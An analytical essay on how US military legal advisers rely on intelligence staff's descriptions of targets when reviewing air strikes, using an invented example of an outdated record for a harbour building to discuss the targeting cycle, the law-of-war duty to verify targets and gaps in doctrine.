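# Military lawyers' deference to intelligence assessments in targeting decisions

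## How a strike is approved and who supplies the facts

Before many planned air and missile strikes, a military lawyer (a legal adviser, or in the United States a judge advocate) tells the commander whether the attack would be lawful. The lawyer usually takes the description of the target from the intelligence staff, who collect and assess information about the enemy. This division of work saves time and leaves each part of the decision to people trained for it, but legal review can fail to correct a wrong description of a building.

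In an invented example, a military database holds an entry for a three-storey building near a harbour. An analyst wrote the entry nine years ago and listed the building's function as "naval headquarters". The entry comes with coordinates, an overhead photograph and a few intelligence reports. An entry or folder of this kind is called a target record. War breaks out, and a planner proposes attacking the building. The intelligence staff say it is a naval headquarters, and the legal adviser correctly says that a force may lawfully attack a naval headquarters. But the navy moved out six years ago and a trade college moved in, and nobody has asked whether the building is still a headquarters.

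The legal question in this case is whether the building is a military objective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine US forces follow when they choose targets, contains the treaty definition. A military objective contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Applying this definition requires legal judgments about how much contribution counts as effective and what makes an advantage definite, as well as plain facts, such as who works in the building this week. The publication gives an example very close to the invented one. Enemy troops who take up position in a school or a shop turn it into a military objective, but if they abandon it, an attacker may no longer be able to treat it as one.

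Whether a force may lawfully attack a target depends on both facts and law, so by convention intelligence staff and legal advisers divide the work. The intelligence staff supply the factual premise, meaning the statement about the target on which the legal opinion rests, and the legal adviser applies the law to it. The resulting opinion is conditional: if this is a naval headquarters, the force may attack it. Problems start when people later in the process hear only that the force may attack. *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security, 2026), an analysis of a missile strike on a school in Iran, concludes that a legal review built on stale data would not have exposed the error.

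The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work in a way that reflects the convention, but they do not state it as a rule in their chapters on the targeting process and staff duties or in their legal appendix. The intelligence directorate of a joint headquarters produces and maintains target intelligence, analyses and documents targets, and sets priorities for collecting more information. The staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, advises on the law of war and reviews the selection of targets for legal compliance. The lawyer's listed duties do not include finding out what a target is, but nothing in the list forbids asking, and the law separately obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets.

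### How lawyers came into the process

Military lawyers had little role in targeting through the Vietnam War. Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel in the United States and Israel, traces this history in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*. He quotes an Army judge advocate of the Second World War who placed himself and his colleagues "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger." In Vietnam, officers kept lawyers out of the rooms where they made targeting decisions. After US troops killed more than 300 civilians in the My Lai massacre of 1968, Army investigators counted poor training in the law of war among its many causes. In 1974 the Department of Defense adopted a Law of War Program that required judge advocates to train personnel and help keep operations lawful.

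Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Conventions and the Protocol. The drafters defined neither phrase. The United States never joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rule as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

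Meier, in *Evolving Role of the Judge Advocate in the 21st Century*, calls the 1983 invasion of Grenada the catalyst for the American judge advocate's role in operations. Judge advocates there drafted rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force) and handled contracts, property claims and war trophies. The Army's law school studied the problem in 1986, and in 1987 the Army introduced "operational law" as a separate discipline. Judge advocates advised on targeting in Panama in 1989. According to Jones, they first took a systematic part in air targeting during the Gulf War of 1990–91, when lawyers in Tampa and in bunkers in Riyadh reviewed the planned targets in Iraq. After 2001, Meier writes, the Army gave its brigades legal sections, which had previously existed only at division level or above.

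Nobody in this history set out to have lawyers duplicate the work of intelligence staff. Article 82 concerns the application of treaties, and the first proposed definition of operational law is a long list of legal subjects, from the law of war to overseas procurement. By the time judge advocates began to review target lists, intelligence staff were already writing the target descriptions. The convention that lawyers supply the law and accept the facts they are given seems to have arisen because they joined the process later. This is an inference from the sequence of events, but it would explain why the convention is so settled and so seldom written down.

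### The six phases of the targeting cycle

US forces choose and strike targets through the joint targeting cycle, called "joint" because several armed services share it. Its six phases can overlap and repeat. The harbour building can go through all six.

In the first phase the commander sets objectives, priorities and guidance. Suppose the commander wants to stop the enemy navy from coordinating its ships.

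The factual premise takes shape in the second phase, target development. Analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, work down from a system to its components and then to single buildings, and open an electronic target folder on each candidate. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as holding the evidence that a building is, for example, an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard, the building goes on a candidate target list. If it then passes two checks, vetting and validation, it joins a list of approved targets, with or without restrictions on how forces may engage it. Commanders nominate targets from those lists, and the joint commander approves a ranked list of the ones to pursue.

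During the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. A mistake about what the building is used for also distorts this estimate, because a planner who believes that naval officers occupy the building has no reason to count students.

The commander decides in the fourth phase, and components assign their forces. Target folders are bulky, so staff condense them into short briefs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have a chance to raise their concerns again before a decision to engage, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

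Units plan and carry out the mission in the fifth phase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for particular attention to target identification and validation at this stage because conditions change during combat. Staff should analyse whether planned targets still serve the objectives, whether the locations are accurate, and how the attack will affect friendly operations. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer a lawful military objective, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. The sixth phase, combat assessment, measures the strike's effects.

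These later checks may catch some errors. For example, someone who compared the folder with a recent photograph might notice a college. But after a building's tenants leave, its coordinates stay the same and it can look much the same from above. A crew can therefore confirm that it has found the building in the folder without learning anything about who is inside.

### Vetting, validation and what the lawyer sees

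Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Validation checks whether a vetted target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place vetting before validation, so the legal check normally follows the intelligence check and builds on it. Their minimum list of bodies that should take part in vetting includes the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the operations staff of the Joint Staff, but no legal office.

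The Joint Chiefs of Staff call vetting optional and reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization, or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. They reason that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and take analysts away from the doubtful cases. The agencies' answers clarify how uncertain a target is, but they do not bind the commander.

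The check best placed to catch a mistaken entry is used for doubtful cases. An entry that has read "naval headquarters" for nine years does not look doubtful, so the check may never happen. Validation does not obviously make up for this, since the people doing it compare the target, as the folder describes it, with the law and the commander's guidance. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes an official manual's warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

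Legal advisers sometimes see much of the underlying material. Montgomery, in *Legal Pespective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, recalls serving as the legal member of the group at US European Command that reviewed all fixed targets for the Kosovo air campaign. On an old recruiting page, the U.S. Army JAG Corps' *International Military Operations*, the Army told prospective lawyers that its attorneys had examined detailed pictures of each potential target in that campaign and drawn up questions for discussion. It also told them that the corps weighs "all the evidence" before anyone can select a target. That claim is advertising and does not fit well with the division of duties in the doctrine, but the account of pictures and questions shows that lawyers do not always work from a one-line label. Jones likewise found that today's advisers have unprecedented access to classified material and that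 some ask for more intelligence on their own initiative.

The analysts remain responsible for combining the sources, maintaining the record and managing further collection. They also develop and maintain the no-strike list, which registers hospitals, schools and other protected places. So a lawyer who checks the list for the harbour building as a precaution is consulting another product of the intelligence staff. If the staff never learned that the college exists, it will be missing from the list too.

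### Planned strikes and strikes decided in minutes

All this describes deliberate targeting, in which staffs prepare a strike over weeks or months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become reachable, during current operations, and it can take minutes or hours. For these targets, the crew and the operations centre go through six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target step begins with validation, which includes the legal check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in both kinds of targeting but concede that analysts might not describe a dynamic target in as much detail before the strike.

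Jones describes how quickly strikes were approved at a special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against the Islamic State. Lawyers, air controllers and others whose approval the commander needed each had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. When every paddle showed green, the commander authorized the strike. A military official who worked there told Jones that the process sometimes took seconds. Such strikes were common. Jones wrote in 2021 that about 85 percent of targets in the campaign against the Islamic State since 2014 had been dynamic, and he cites a Human Rights Watch finding that time-sensitive strikes tend to kill and injure more civilians than planned ones.

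The convention can be dangerous even when there is plenty of time to plan a strike. The lawyers Jones interviewed more or less felt that it was dangerous only when time was short. They described themselves as "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning confident in the intelligence, and admitted to serious gaps with dynamic ones. But a lawyer who knows that the facts are thin can say so. With a planned target, a thick folder is reassuring, and people can mistake an old error in it for established fact for years. The same error can also affect dynamic strikes, because some dynamic targets are already on an approved list but were left out of the current plan.

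### Advice without a veto

The commander decides whether to strike, and the legal adviser cannot overrule that decision. *Legal Support to Military Operations* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016) describes the staff judge advocate as the commander's principal legal adviser, who reports directly to the commander and provides advice and recommendations throughout planning and execution. Jones documents a case in Afghanistan in which a legal adviser made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. The adviser's objection was about the facts as much as the law, which shows that lawyers do not always defer on the facts, though in this case the doubt was obvious.

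Commanders can also keep the lawyer at a distance. During the Gulf War an air force planner had a legal adviser removed from the targeting cell over what Jones calls a clash of personalities. More often, though, his interviewees described commanders who asked them "can we go ahead?" and treated the reply as permission, or even as moral absolution. One lawyer said his advice had an "almost divine power." Such a commander will probably hear "yes, if it is a headquarters" as an unconditional yes.

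### Where software enters

A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is software that sorts data and proposes, ranks or describes targets for people to decide on. The idea is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff already classed targeting automation as "decision support technology" and urged commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle where possible, while maintaining due diligence in analysis.

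They mean the whole targeting cycle, for both planned and dynamic strikes. The second phase matters most for the factual premise, because that is when staff fill target folders and build target lists. Software can help with this work, and it can also help find and identify targets in the fifth phase. Both uses come before the legal check. If a program draws on the nine-year-old entry and puts the harbour building on a new list, the legal adviser receives the old premise with a new date, and the legal answer about naval headquarters stays the same.

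## What the law of war says about checking the facts

A legal adviser who confirms that a force may attack a naval headquarters has answered only part of the legal question, because the law of war also requires the attacker to try to find out whether the building is one. How hard the attacker must try and who must do the checking are legal questions too, so the work does not divide neatly between analysts who know the facts and lawyers who know the law.

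### The duty to verify

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires states to have legal advisers available. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan an attack or decide to launch it must do "everything feasible" to check that their targets are military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects or specially protected places such as hospitals, and that nothing else in the Protocol prohibits the attack.

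This is a duty to make an effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still hit the wrong building. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that armies need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get the most reliable information they can before an attack. Quéguiner, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who was writing in a personal capacity, adds that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker has to update the information in case the target has changed. That requirement fits the harbour building, which an analyst described correctly nine years ago, three years before the navy left.

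How much checking the law requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the word to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's online casebook acknowledges that people still disagree about which precautions are feasible, and it lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the relevant factors. The harbour building is an easy case by that measure, because planners have weeks, the building cannot move, and getting a recent photograph or searching the internet takes very little effort. Planners can do far less checking on a rocket launcher that will drive off in ten minutes.

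Article 57(1) contains a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects during military operations. Quéguiner argues that this provision, often read as a preamble, creates obligations of its own, because it covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting, while the second paragraph of the article applies only to attacks. According to a post on urban warfare published by the ICRC (2019), neither constant care nor the duty to verify is confined to a particular moment. Commanders can therefore collect information early, so that they less often have to decide without enough of it. When they still lack information, the law may require them to slow down or stop until they know more.

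On this reading, keeping target records current during a war is one of the precautions. It is less clear whether the duty also applies in peacetime, when many entries go out of date, because the ICRC's commentary defines military operations as activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat".

### What the law presumes in case of doubt

Two other articles set out what attackers must assume when they are unsure. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

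These presumptions apply only when somebody is in doubt, so they give limited protection against an outdated target record. Article 52(3) covers a trade college because it normally serves a civilian purpose. But a planner who has only the target record does not know the college is there. The record describes a naval headquarters, which is military by its nature, so nobody doubts the target. The duty to verify applies even when nobody is in doubt, which makes it the more important rule for this kind of error.

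Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, notes that some parties to the Protocol do not let the presumption override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. He cites the British military manual of 2004.

### Which of these rules bind the United States

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that it was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". American officials have nevertheless said that parts of it reflect customary law. Richard (2019), an Air Force lawyer, collected these statements in *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* because the government had never published a complete official position. Richard describes the United States as a persistent objector to many of the Protocol's new rules, so each rule has to be examined separately to determine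 whether it binds the United States.

The duties to verify and to take constant care are more settled. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that Articles 57(1) and 57(2)(a) are customary law and bind the United States, and Just Security's analysis of the same strike takes the same view of Article 57. The exact wording of the customary rule is open to argument. At a roundtable in Sanremo, one speaker accepted that custom requires certain precautions but said there were disagreements about how the customary rule's scope and wording compare with Article 57 (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). The speaker, who cautioned that these views were not necessarily those of the Israel Defense Forces, noted that Israel has not joined the Protocol either.

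The US Department of Defense sets out its reading of the law in its *Law of War Manual*, the legal guidance for its personnel. According to Kumar, the manual treats precautions as things forces must actively do, but it requires due regard or diligence, not everything possible. The practical difference between this standard and "everything feasible" is probably small, though the manual's standard sounds weaker. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar whom Quéguiner quotes, describes the treaty duty itself as one of "due diligence and acting in good faith".

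In the 2016 edition of its manual, the Department of Defense stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Richard traces this position to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had doubted that such a presumption could work in combat and wanted a reservation to it if the United States ever ratified the Protocol. The department reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military, and this presumption is the starting point for a good-faith judgment.

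The revision is an improvement for civilians, but it does not deal directly with stale records. In the passage Schmitt quotes, the department does not specify how good information must be to overcome the presumption. The nine-year-old entry is available information that indicates a military objective, so a planner who read the new rule carelessly could treat the entry alone as sufficient. The rule protects the college only if good faith includes checking how old the entry is.

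### Relying on information from other people

Paragraph 2195 of the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol deals with second-hand information. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes the main part of it ("IHL" is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war). The commentators accept that people who plan or decide on attacks will use information from others and cannot be expected to know the target personally. But relying on others does not reduce their responsibility, and "even if there is only slight doubt", they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance. The commentators add that evaluating the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy".

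The paragraph requires planners who have slight doubt to ask for more information, but it does not forbid the attack. If the extra information removes the doubt, they may go ahead. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, also points out that collecting more may not be feasible in the circumstances. The commentary is an influential interpretation, but it is not itself binding.

People also tend to remember the paragraph's sentence about doubt and forget the one about accuracy, which calls for a serious check whether or not anyone has a doubt. The American practice of reserving vetting for doubtful targets fits the sentence about doubt better, but that does not make the practice unlawful. Analysts also check information while they build a target folder, and a force could meet the accuracy requirement at that point. But if nobody has looked at the entry since the analyst wrote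 it, it is hard to say when the serious check took place.

The duty also extends to how a commander organises intelligence work. In May 1999 the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia appointed a committee to advise whether to investigate NATO's bombing campaign there. The committee worked only from documents and delivered its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* in 2000. In paragraph 29, which Voss quotes, it wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. This was advice to a prosecutor, and no court adopted it as a ruling at the time. The point is still sensible, because a commander who checks each target folder carefully may fail if the system that fills the folders never revisits old entries.

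Many armed forces already accept that commanders must obtain the best possible intelligence. Voss lists ten countries whose military manuals the ICRC cites on this point, including Australia, France, Nigeria and Sweden. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the obligation can extend to the highest levels of command, because senior commanders can order measures that junior ones have no authority to take. The officer who approves a strike on the harbour building, for example, may need someone more senior to order a review of thousands of old entries.

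### Whether the duty falls on the legal adviser

Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A legal adviser does not decide, so the argument is about whether advising on an attack counts as planning it.

The Protocol's wording gives decent support for extending the duty to verify to the legal adviser. The drafters wrote "plan or decide", so they must have had people other than the final decision-maker in mind, and a modern air strike is planned by a staff. The planners have to verify, among other things, that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack, which is what a legal adviser checks. Just Security's analysis assigns part of the responsibility for verification to operational lawyers, alongside targeting officers and the commander. Quéguiner does not mention lawyers on this point, but he writes that the chain of decision-making has as many levels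 of liability as links. The judge advocate appears to be one of those links in the American process.

The case against treating legal advisers as planners relies on their lack of authority. Paragraph 2195 expects planners to call for information and order their subordinates to carry out reconnaissance, and a legal adviser usually has no reconnaissance units to command. The Protocol also deals with advisers separately, in Article 82, which gives them the job of advising commanders on how to apply the law. It would be odd to call them advisers there if Article 57 already made them planners. Quéguiner divides responsibility between two groups. The intelligence services answer for unreliable information, and the planning and decision-making authorities answer if they make a wrong decision on reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

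The case against treating a legal adviser as someone who plans an attack seems stronger when the adviser only reviews finished proposals. An adviser who helps to choose targets, or who works in a planning cell and removes candidates from the list, is much closer to planning in the ordinary sense. Rank and job title do not settle the question, and the treaty can be read either way.

Even if the duty belongs only to the commander and the planners, an adviser who asks for the date of the entry is still doing legal work. The adviser's job includes advising on whether they have done "everything feasible", as Article 57 requires, and the adviser cannot do that without knowing what the staff did to verify the target and when. The narrow reading affects whether an adviser who fails to ask personally breaks the law, but under either reading that failure leaves the commander with incomplete advice.

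### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by how the situation appeared at the time, not by what investigators learn later. The classic case concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in 1944. Expecting Soviet forces to pursue him, he ordered his troops to evacuate the population and destroy houses, roads and anything else the enemy could use. The pursuit did not come, and in 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well have been unnecessary. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because conditions as they appeared to him at the time could have led him to conclude honestly that the destruction was necessary.

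The case gives only limited help with the harbour building. It was about destroying property during a retreat, and Rendulic had no sure way to check his prediction of what an enemy army would do, whereas somebody can look up how a building is currently being used.

The Yugoslavia tribunal put more weight on reasonableness when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around besieged Sarajevo. The trial chamber held in 2003 that an attacker may strike an object only if it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the object is contributing to military action. The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The chamber applied it by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would expect after making reasonable use of the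 available information.

Under *Galić*, therefore, a belief must be reasonable as well as honest. It is less clear whether the available information means only the contents of the folder or everything the commander could have obtained with a normal effort. On ratifying the Protocol, the British government stated that commanders necessarily decide on their assessment of the information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to them at the time. This wording protects a commander from being judged in hindsight, but it covers more than the folder. A photograph of the college that sits in another office's archive, or on the college's own website, is reasonably available to a planner with three weeks to prepare.

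### How certain an attacker must be

None of these rules sets a percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Voss reports that experts convened by the ICRC to discuss proportionality did not agree on a standard for judging decision-makers, although every suggestion included "reasonable", "honest" or both. In its guidance on attacking civilians who take part in fighting, the ICRC rejects the strict standard of a criminal trial and asks for the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances.

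Quéguiner is more demanding. He thinks a commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military, and that bombing on mere suspicion automatically violates the ban on attacking civilians. His example is the 2003 American campaign against Iraqi leaders, in which US forces bombed buildings on fairly good evidence that a senior figure was inside. Some of that evidence came from tracing satellite phones, which locates only the phone, and the owner may have given it to someone else. For an attack on a particular person, Quéguiner wants definite knowledge of the target's name and function.

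Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former military lawyer, wanted to make the test more explicit. In a 2012 article, he proposed adding a "quantum of information" to it, modeled on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Courts applying that amendment require different amounts of evidence for different intrusions, so police can stop a person briefly on less evidence than they need to search a house. The advantage of such a standard is that a commander would have to point to evidence, and a reviewer could later ask whether it was enough.

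In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating certainty as a single threshold that an attacker must cross, because this does not reflect how forces choose targets in practice and does not strike the law's balance properly. In later work, Schmitt writes that there is no fixed threshold and that the certainty required depends on the circumstances. Voss similarly describes decision-makers as considering the intelligence they have, how urgent the strike is, and what will happen to their own forces or to civilians if they are wrong.

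A variable standard is better than a fixed one, because the same degree of doubt matters less for an isolated bunker than for a building in a town. But it gives an adviser little to measure against, and a commander in a hurry can find circumstances to justify a less demanding standard.

All these standards depend on how confident the commander is, which is a problem in the case of the harbour building because an old record can make a commander very confident. Someone who has read a thick folder might sincerely claim to be 95 percent sure. It is more useful to ask where the confidence comes from, which leads back to the duty to verify.

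### Honest mistakes

Lawyers disagree about whether the force would break the law by destroying the college if it sincerely believed the college was a naval headquarters.

One view, set out in Just Security's analysis, is that the rule against attacking civilian objects is objective, meaning the target must actually be a military objective. On this view, a sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful, although it may reduce or remove personal blame. If the attackers also failed to take reasonable steps to verify the target, that is a separate violation.

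Quéguiner is more lenient about mistakes. He regards some as inevitable, and he counts the victims of mistaken identification among "collateral casualties", which the law tolerates if they are not excessive. There is a good argument for this view, but only where the commander made the necessary checks. If every wrong identification broke the law, a commander who had done everything feasible to verify a target would comply with Article 57 and still commit a violation.

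The American position depends on good faith. The *Law of War Manual*, as Kumar quotes it, requires people using force to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Poor military judgment, including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself violate the obligation to take precautions. Just Security's analysis interprets the American test as requiring a belief that is reasonable as well as sincere. On that reading, the United States and its critics agree about most cases but disagree about an attacker who is careful and still wrong. That attacker's strike is lawful on the American view but a violation on the objective view. If good faith meant only sincerity, the test would also excuse a planner who never checked the date of the intelligence, and the duty of diligence would require little.

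A state can violate the law of war without any individual committing a war crime. Kumar notes that the judges in *Galić* treated a reckless attack on civilians as a wilful one, while the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so a planner who merely failed to notice an old date would probably not be guilty under it.

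### When reliance is reasonable

Planners and commanders may rely on an intelligence assessment without repeating the analysts' work. The law expects them to, since paragraph 2195 accepts that they will not know the target personally. But reliance is reasonable only if the assessment supports the particular fact the legal opinion depends on, as of the day of the attack.

Voss explains that imagery captures one moment and cannot show the inside of a building, and that an intercepted conversation shows at best what the speaker believes. A photograph from last week may prove that the harbour building is standing without showing who works there. An assessment that combines a recent photograph with recent radio emissions from the same coordinates is a much better basis for an attack. Voss expects analysts to be able to explain their sources, uncertainty and any alternative explanations, and tells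 decision-makers to press for answers they have not received.

How much checking is feasible also depends on the time available. A commander whose troops are under fire can reasonably act on a short report from a previously reliable source, because there may be no feasible way to learn more. The same report would be a poor basis for a strike planned over three weeks. Just Security's analysis seems correct to treat reasonably current data as the minimum that feasibility requires for planned strikes on fixed targets.

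Reliance is unreasonable when planners ignore a known sign that something is wrong, and also when they have no such sign only because nobody looked. The planner at the harbour has a nine-year-old entry, a stationary target, weeks to spare and easy ways to check. Even if everyone sincerely believes the folder, the force has not done everything feasible to verify the target until somebody finds out who uses the building now.

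## What military doctrine tells legal advisers to do

In their public targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for a lawyer to be available throughout the targeting process. Their description of the lawyer's role doesn't say whether the lawyer should accept the intelligence or test it, for example by asking who uses a harbour building now.

The omission matters because doctrine, the official guidance on how armed forces operate, influences how headquarters staff work. The Joint Chiefs call their doctrine authoritative and expect commanders to follow it unless exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. A junior lawyer would find it easier to ask a room full of intelligence officers how old their information is if they could cite a sentence of doctrine.

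### The American targeting manual

Joint Publication 3-60, dated September 2018, has a seven-page legal appendix that ends with a short paragraph on the staff judge advocate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that this officer or a representative must be "immediately available" and that staffs should consult them at every level of command, during both planning and execution. Their stated reason is that international law is complex. They add that involving the lawyer early improves targeting and can prevent violations, but they do not list doubtful facts as a reason to call the lawyer.

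The appendix requires more of the targeting staff than of the lawyers. "Targeteers", the people who develop targets, must be able to understand and apply the basic principles of international law, but the appendix does not require lawyers to understand how analysts identify a target. The Joint Chiefs do tell staffs to consult the lawyer when civilians are mixed in with a target or the enemy is using them as human shields. In those situations someone already knows that civilians are there, so the instruction would not help the trade college.

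The Joint Chiefs also accept that target intelligence may turn out to be faulty before an attack starts or finishes. In that passage they do not say who should look for the fault or who should be told about it. They make planners responsible for ensuring that forces attack military objectives and not civilian objects.

An adviser who questions old intelligence can still find some support in the manual. The Joint Chiefs treat a target as fully developed only when there is enough intelligence to meet the "operational and legal requirements" for attacking it. If the law requires the force to know how the enemy uses a building now, a nine-year-old entry does not meet that requirement, and a lawyer who says so is applying the doctrine as written. The lawyer's listed duties also include advising on "other pertinent issues" in target decisions, which is broad enough to cover an outdated record.

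The manual also contains several places to take a doubt, although the Joint Chiefs do not tell the lawyer to use them:

- The intelligence directorate manages collection priorities, and its analysts can request more information when a target folder has gaps.
- The civil-military operations staff advise on protecting civilians and protected sites, so they may know about a college that the analysts have missed.
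- The joint targeting coordination board, which a deputy commander or another senior officer usually chairs, can take up disputes about particular targets that the staff have not settled.

The lawyer can also go straight to the commander, because staff judge advocates report to the commander directly.

### Manuals the public cannot read

The 2018 edition may no longer be current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) note in a March 2025 chart of their publications that web access to current joint publications requires a military access card. Voss, who cites only public documents, warns that newer versions of some American doctrine exist or may exist but cannot be freely released.

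The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 manual on legal support, *Joint Publication 1-04*, makes the staff judge advocate the commander's principal legal adviser. A publication numbered 3-84, which appears on the 2025 chart, seems to have replaced it. The newer manual is the obvious place for an instruction to question target intelligence, but here too, people outside the armed forces have no easy way to check whether it contains one.

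The US Army issued *Legal Support to Operations* (FM 3-84) in September 2023 to replace a manual from June 2020. The new manual is public. It leaves the details of the law of war to two other manuals and names the restricted joint publication as the baseline for legal support in joint operations. Its chapter on the work of legal staff covers the targeting process in less than a page.

Still, the Army's introduction comes closer than the joint manual to requiring lawyers to know the facts. Legal personnel must "understand the situation in width, depth, and context" and then give sound advice. An adviser could reasonably cite this when asking for a target's source material, but it applies to all legal work, including contracts and courts-martial, and does not mention target intelligence. The Army's list of legal tasks does include "intelligence law", but this concerns the rules that intelligence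 staff must follow, and a lawyer can know those rules well without knowing how reliable a particular report is.

The manual also includes a sample "legal running estimate", an assessment that a legal section keeps up to date during an operation. An adviser could use it to record that nobody has confirmed who occupies the harbour building, so that the next shift would know.

### NATO and British guidance

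NATO issued a new edition of its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* in November 2021. It added a chapter on intelligence support and made lawfulness one of its principles of targeting. It removed references to vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, because NATO regards vetting as a national responsibility. A NATO legal adviser may therefore be working from a target description that another country's analysts have checked by their own methods, or have not checked.

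NATO also dropped the term "red card holder", which commonly means a national representative who can keep their country's forces out of a strike. Dropping the term does not abolish the power, and the doctrine has a section on national approvals. A legal adviser in a coalition may therefore need to raise a doubt with national superiors as well as with NATO staff.

The document's clearest statement about legal review comes from the United States, which refused to accept that a gender adviser must review targets before validation. It said its own joint doctrine requires the intelligence staff, the operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets to make sure they meet military objectives and comply with the law of war. That sentence gives all three offices the same purpose and does not limit the lawyer to the legal part. Read literally, it requires the lawyer to review whether a target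 is a military objective, including the facts behind that conclusion. But this reading relies heavily on one sentence, and the American officials who wrote it were arguing about gender advisers and probably expected each office to stay within its own field.

The United States also objected to NATO's version of the presumption that protects normally civilian objects in case of doubt. The Department of Defense adopted a presumption of its own in 2023, so this objection no longer matches American policy. Legal advisers in NATO operations have good reason to ask whether anyone has doubts, because the presumption applies only when there is doubt.

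The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine on legal support, *JDP 3-46* (third edition, June 2018), covers legal risk, the adviser's position in the headquarters and the support the adviser needs. The 2004 British manual on the law of armed conflict is more specific about intelligence, but it addresses the commander. In a passage that Voss quotes, it says that a commander who "makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence", reviews it and concludes in good faith that the target is military does not automatically break the law if the target proves to be civilian. A British adviser who wants to assure a commander of this protection has to ask what efforts the staff made.

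### Questions that leave the analysis to the analysts

Legal advisers cannot redo an intelligence assessment and should not try. Most do not have the training to interpret a radar emission, and an amateur analysis would only add another source of error. But they can ask an analyst to explain a conclusion, which takes much less expertise than reaching it.

Voss suggests questions about intelligence for the people who decide on attacks, mainly commanders, but lawyers depend on the same assessments. The questions are what general weaknesses a type of intelligence has, how accurate the particular item is and on what basis, whether anything else could explain it, and what other intelligence could support or disprove the conclusion. Voss also lists good practices for verification, including reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and whenever new information arrives.

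The age of the information is the simplest thing to ask about and, for the harbour building, the most useful. The adviser needs to ask for the date of the newest evidence about who uses the building, not the date of the target folder. According to the Joint Chiefs, software assembles an electronic target folder from databases and image stores when somebody requests it. A folder assembled this morning can therefore contain a description from nine years ago, and a recent photograph makes the folder look even more current.

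The adviser can then ask what the description is based on. The request should be easy to meet, because Voss lists source documentation among the minimum items that analysts must supply before a target can go forward for validation. If the documentation consists of the old entry and three later reports that repeat it, the adviser can see, without judging any intelligence, that the later reports add no independent support.

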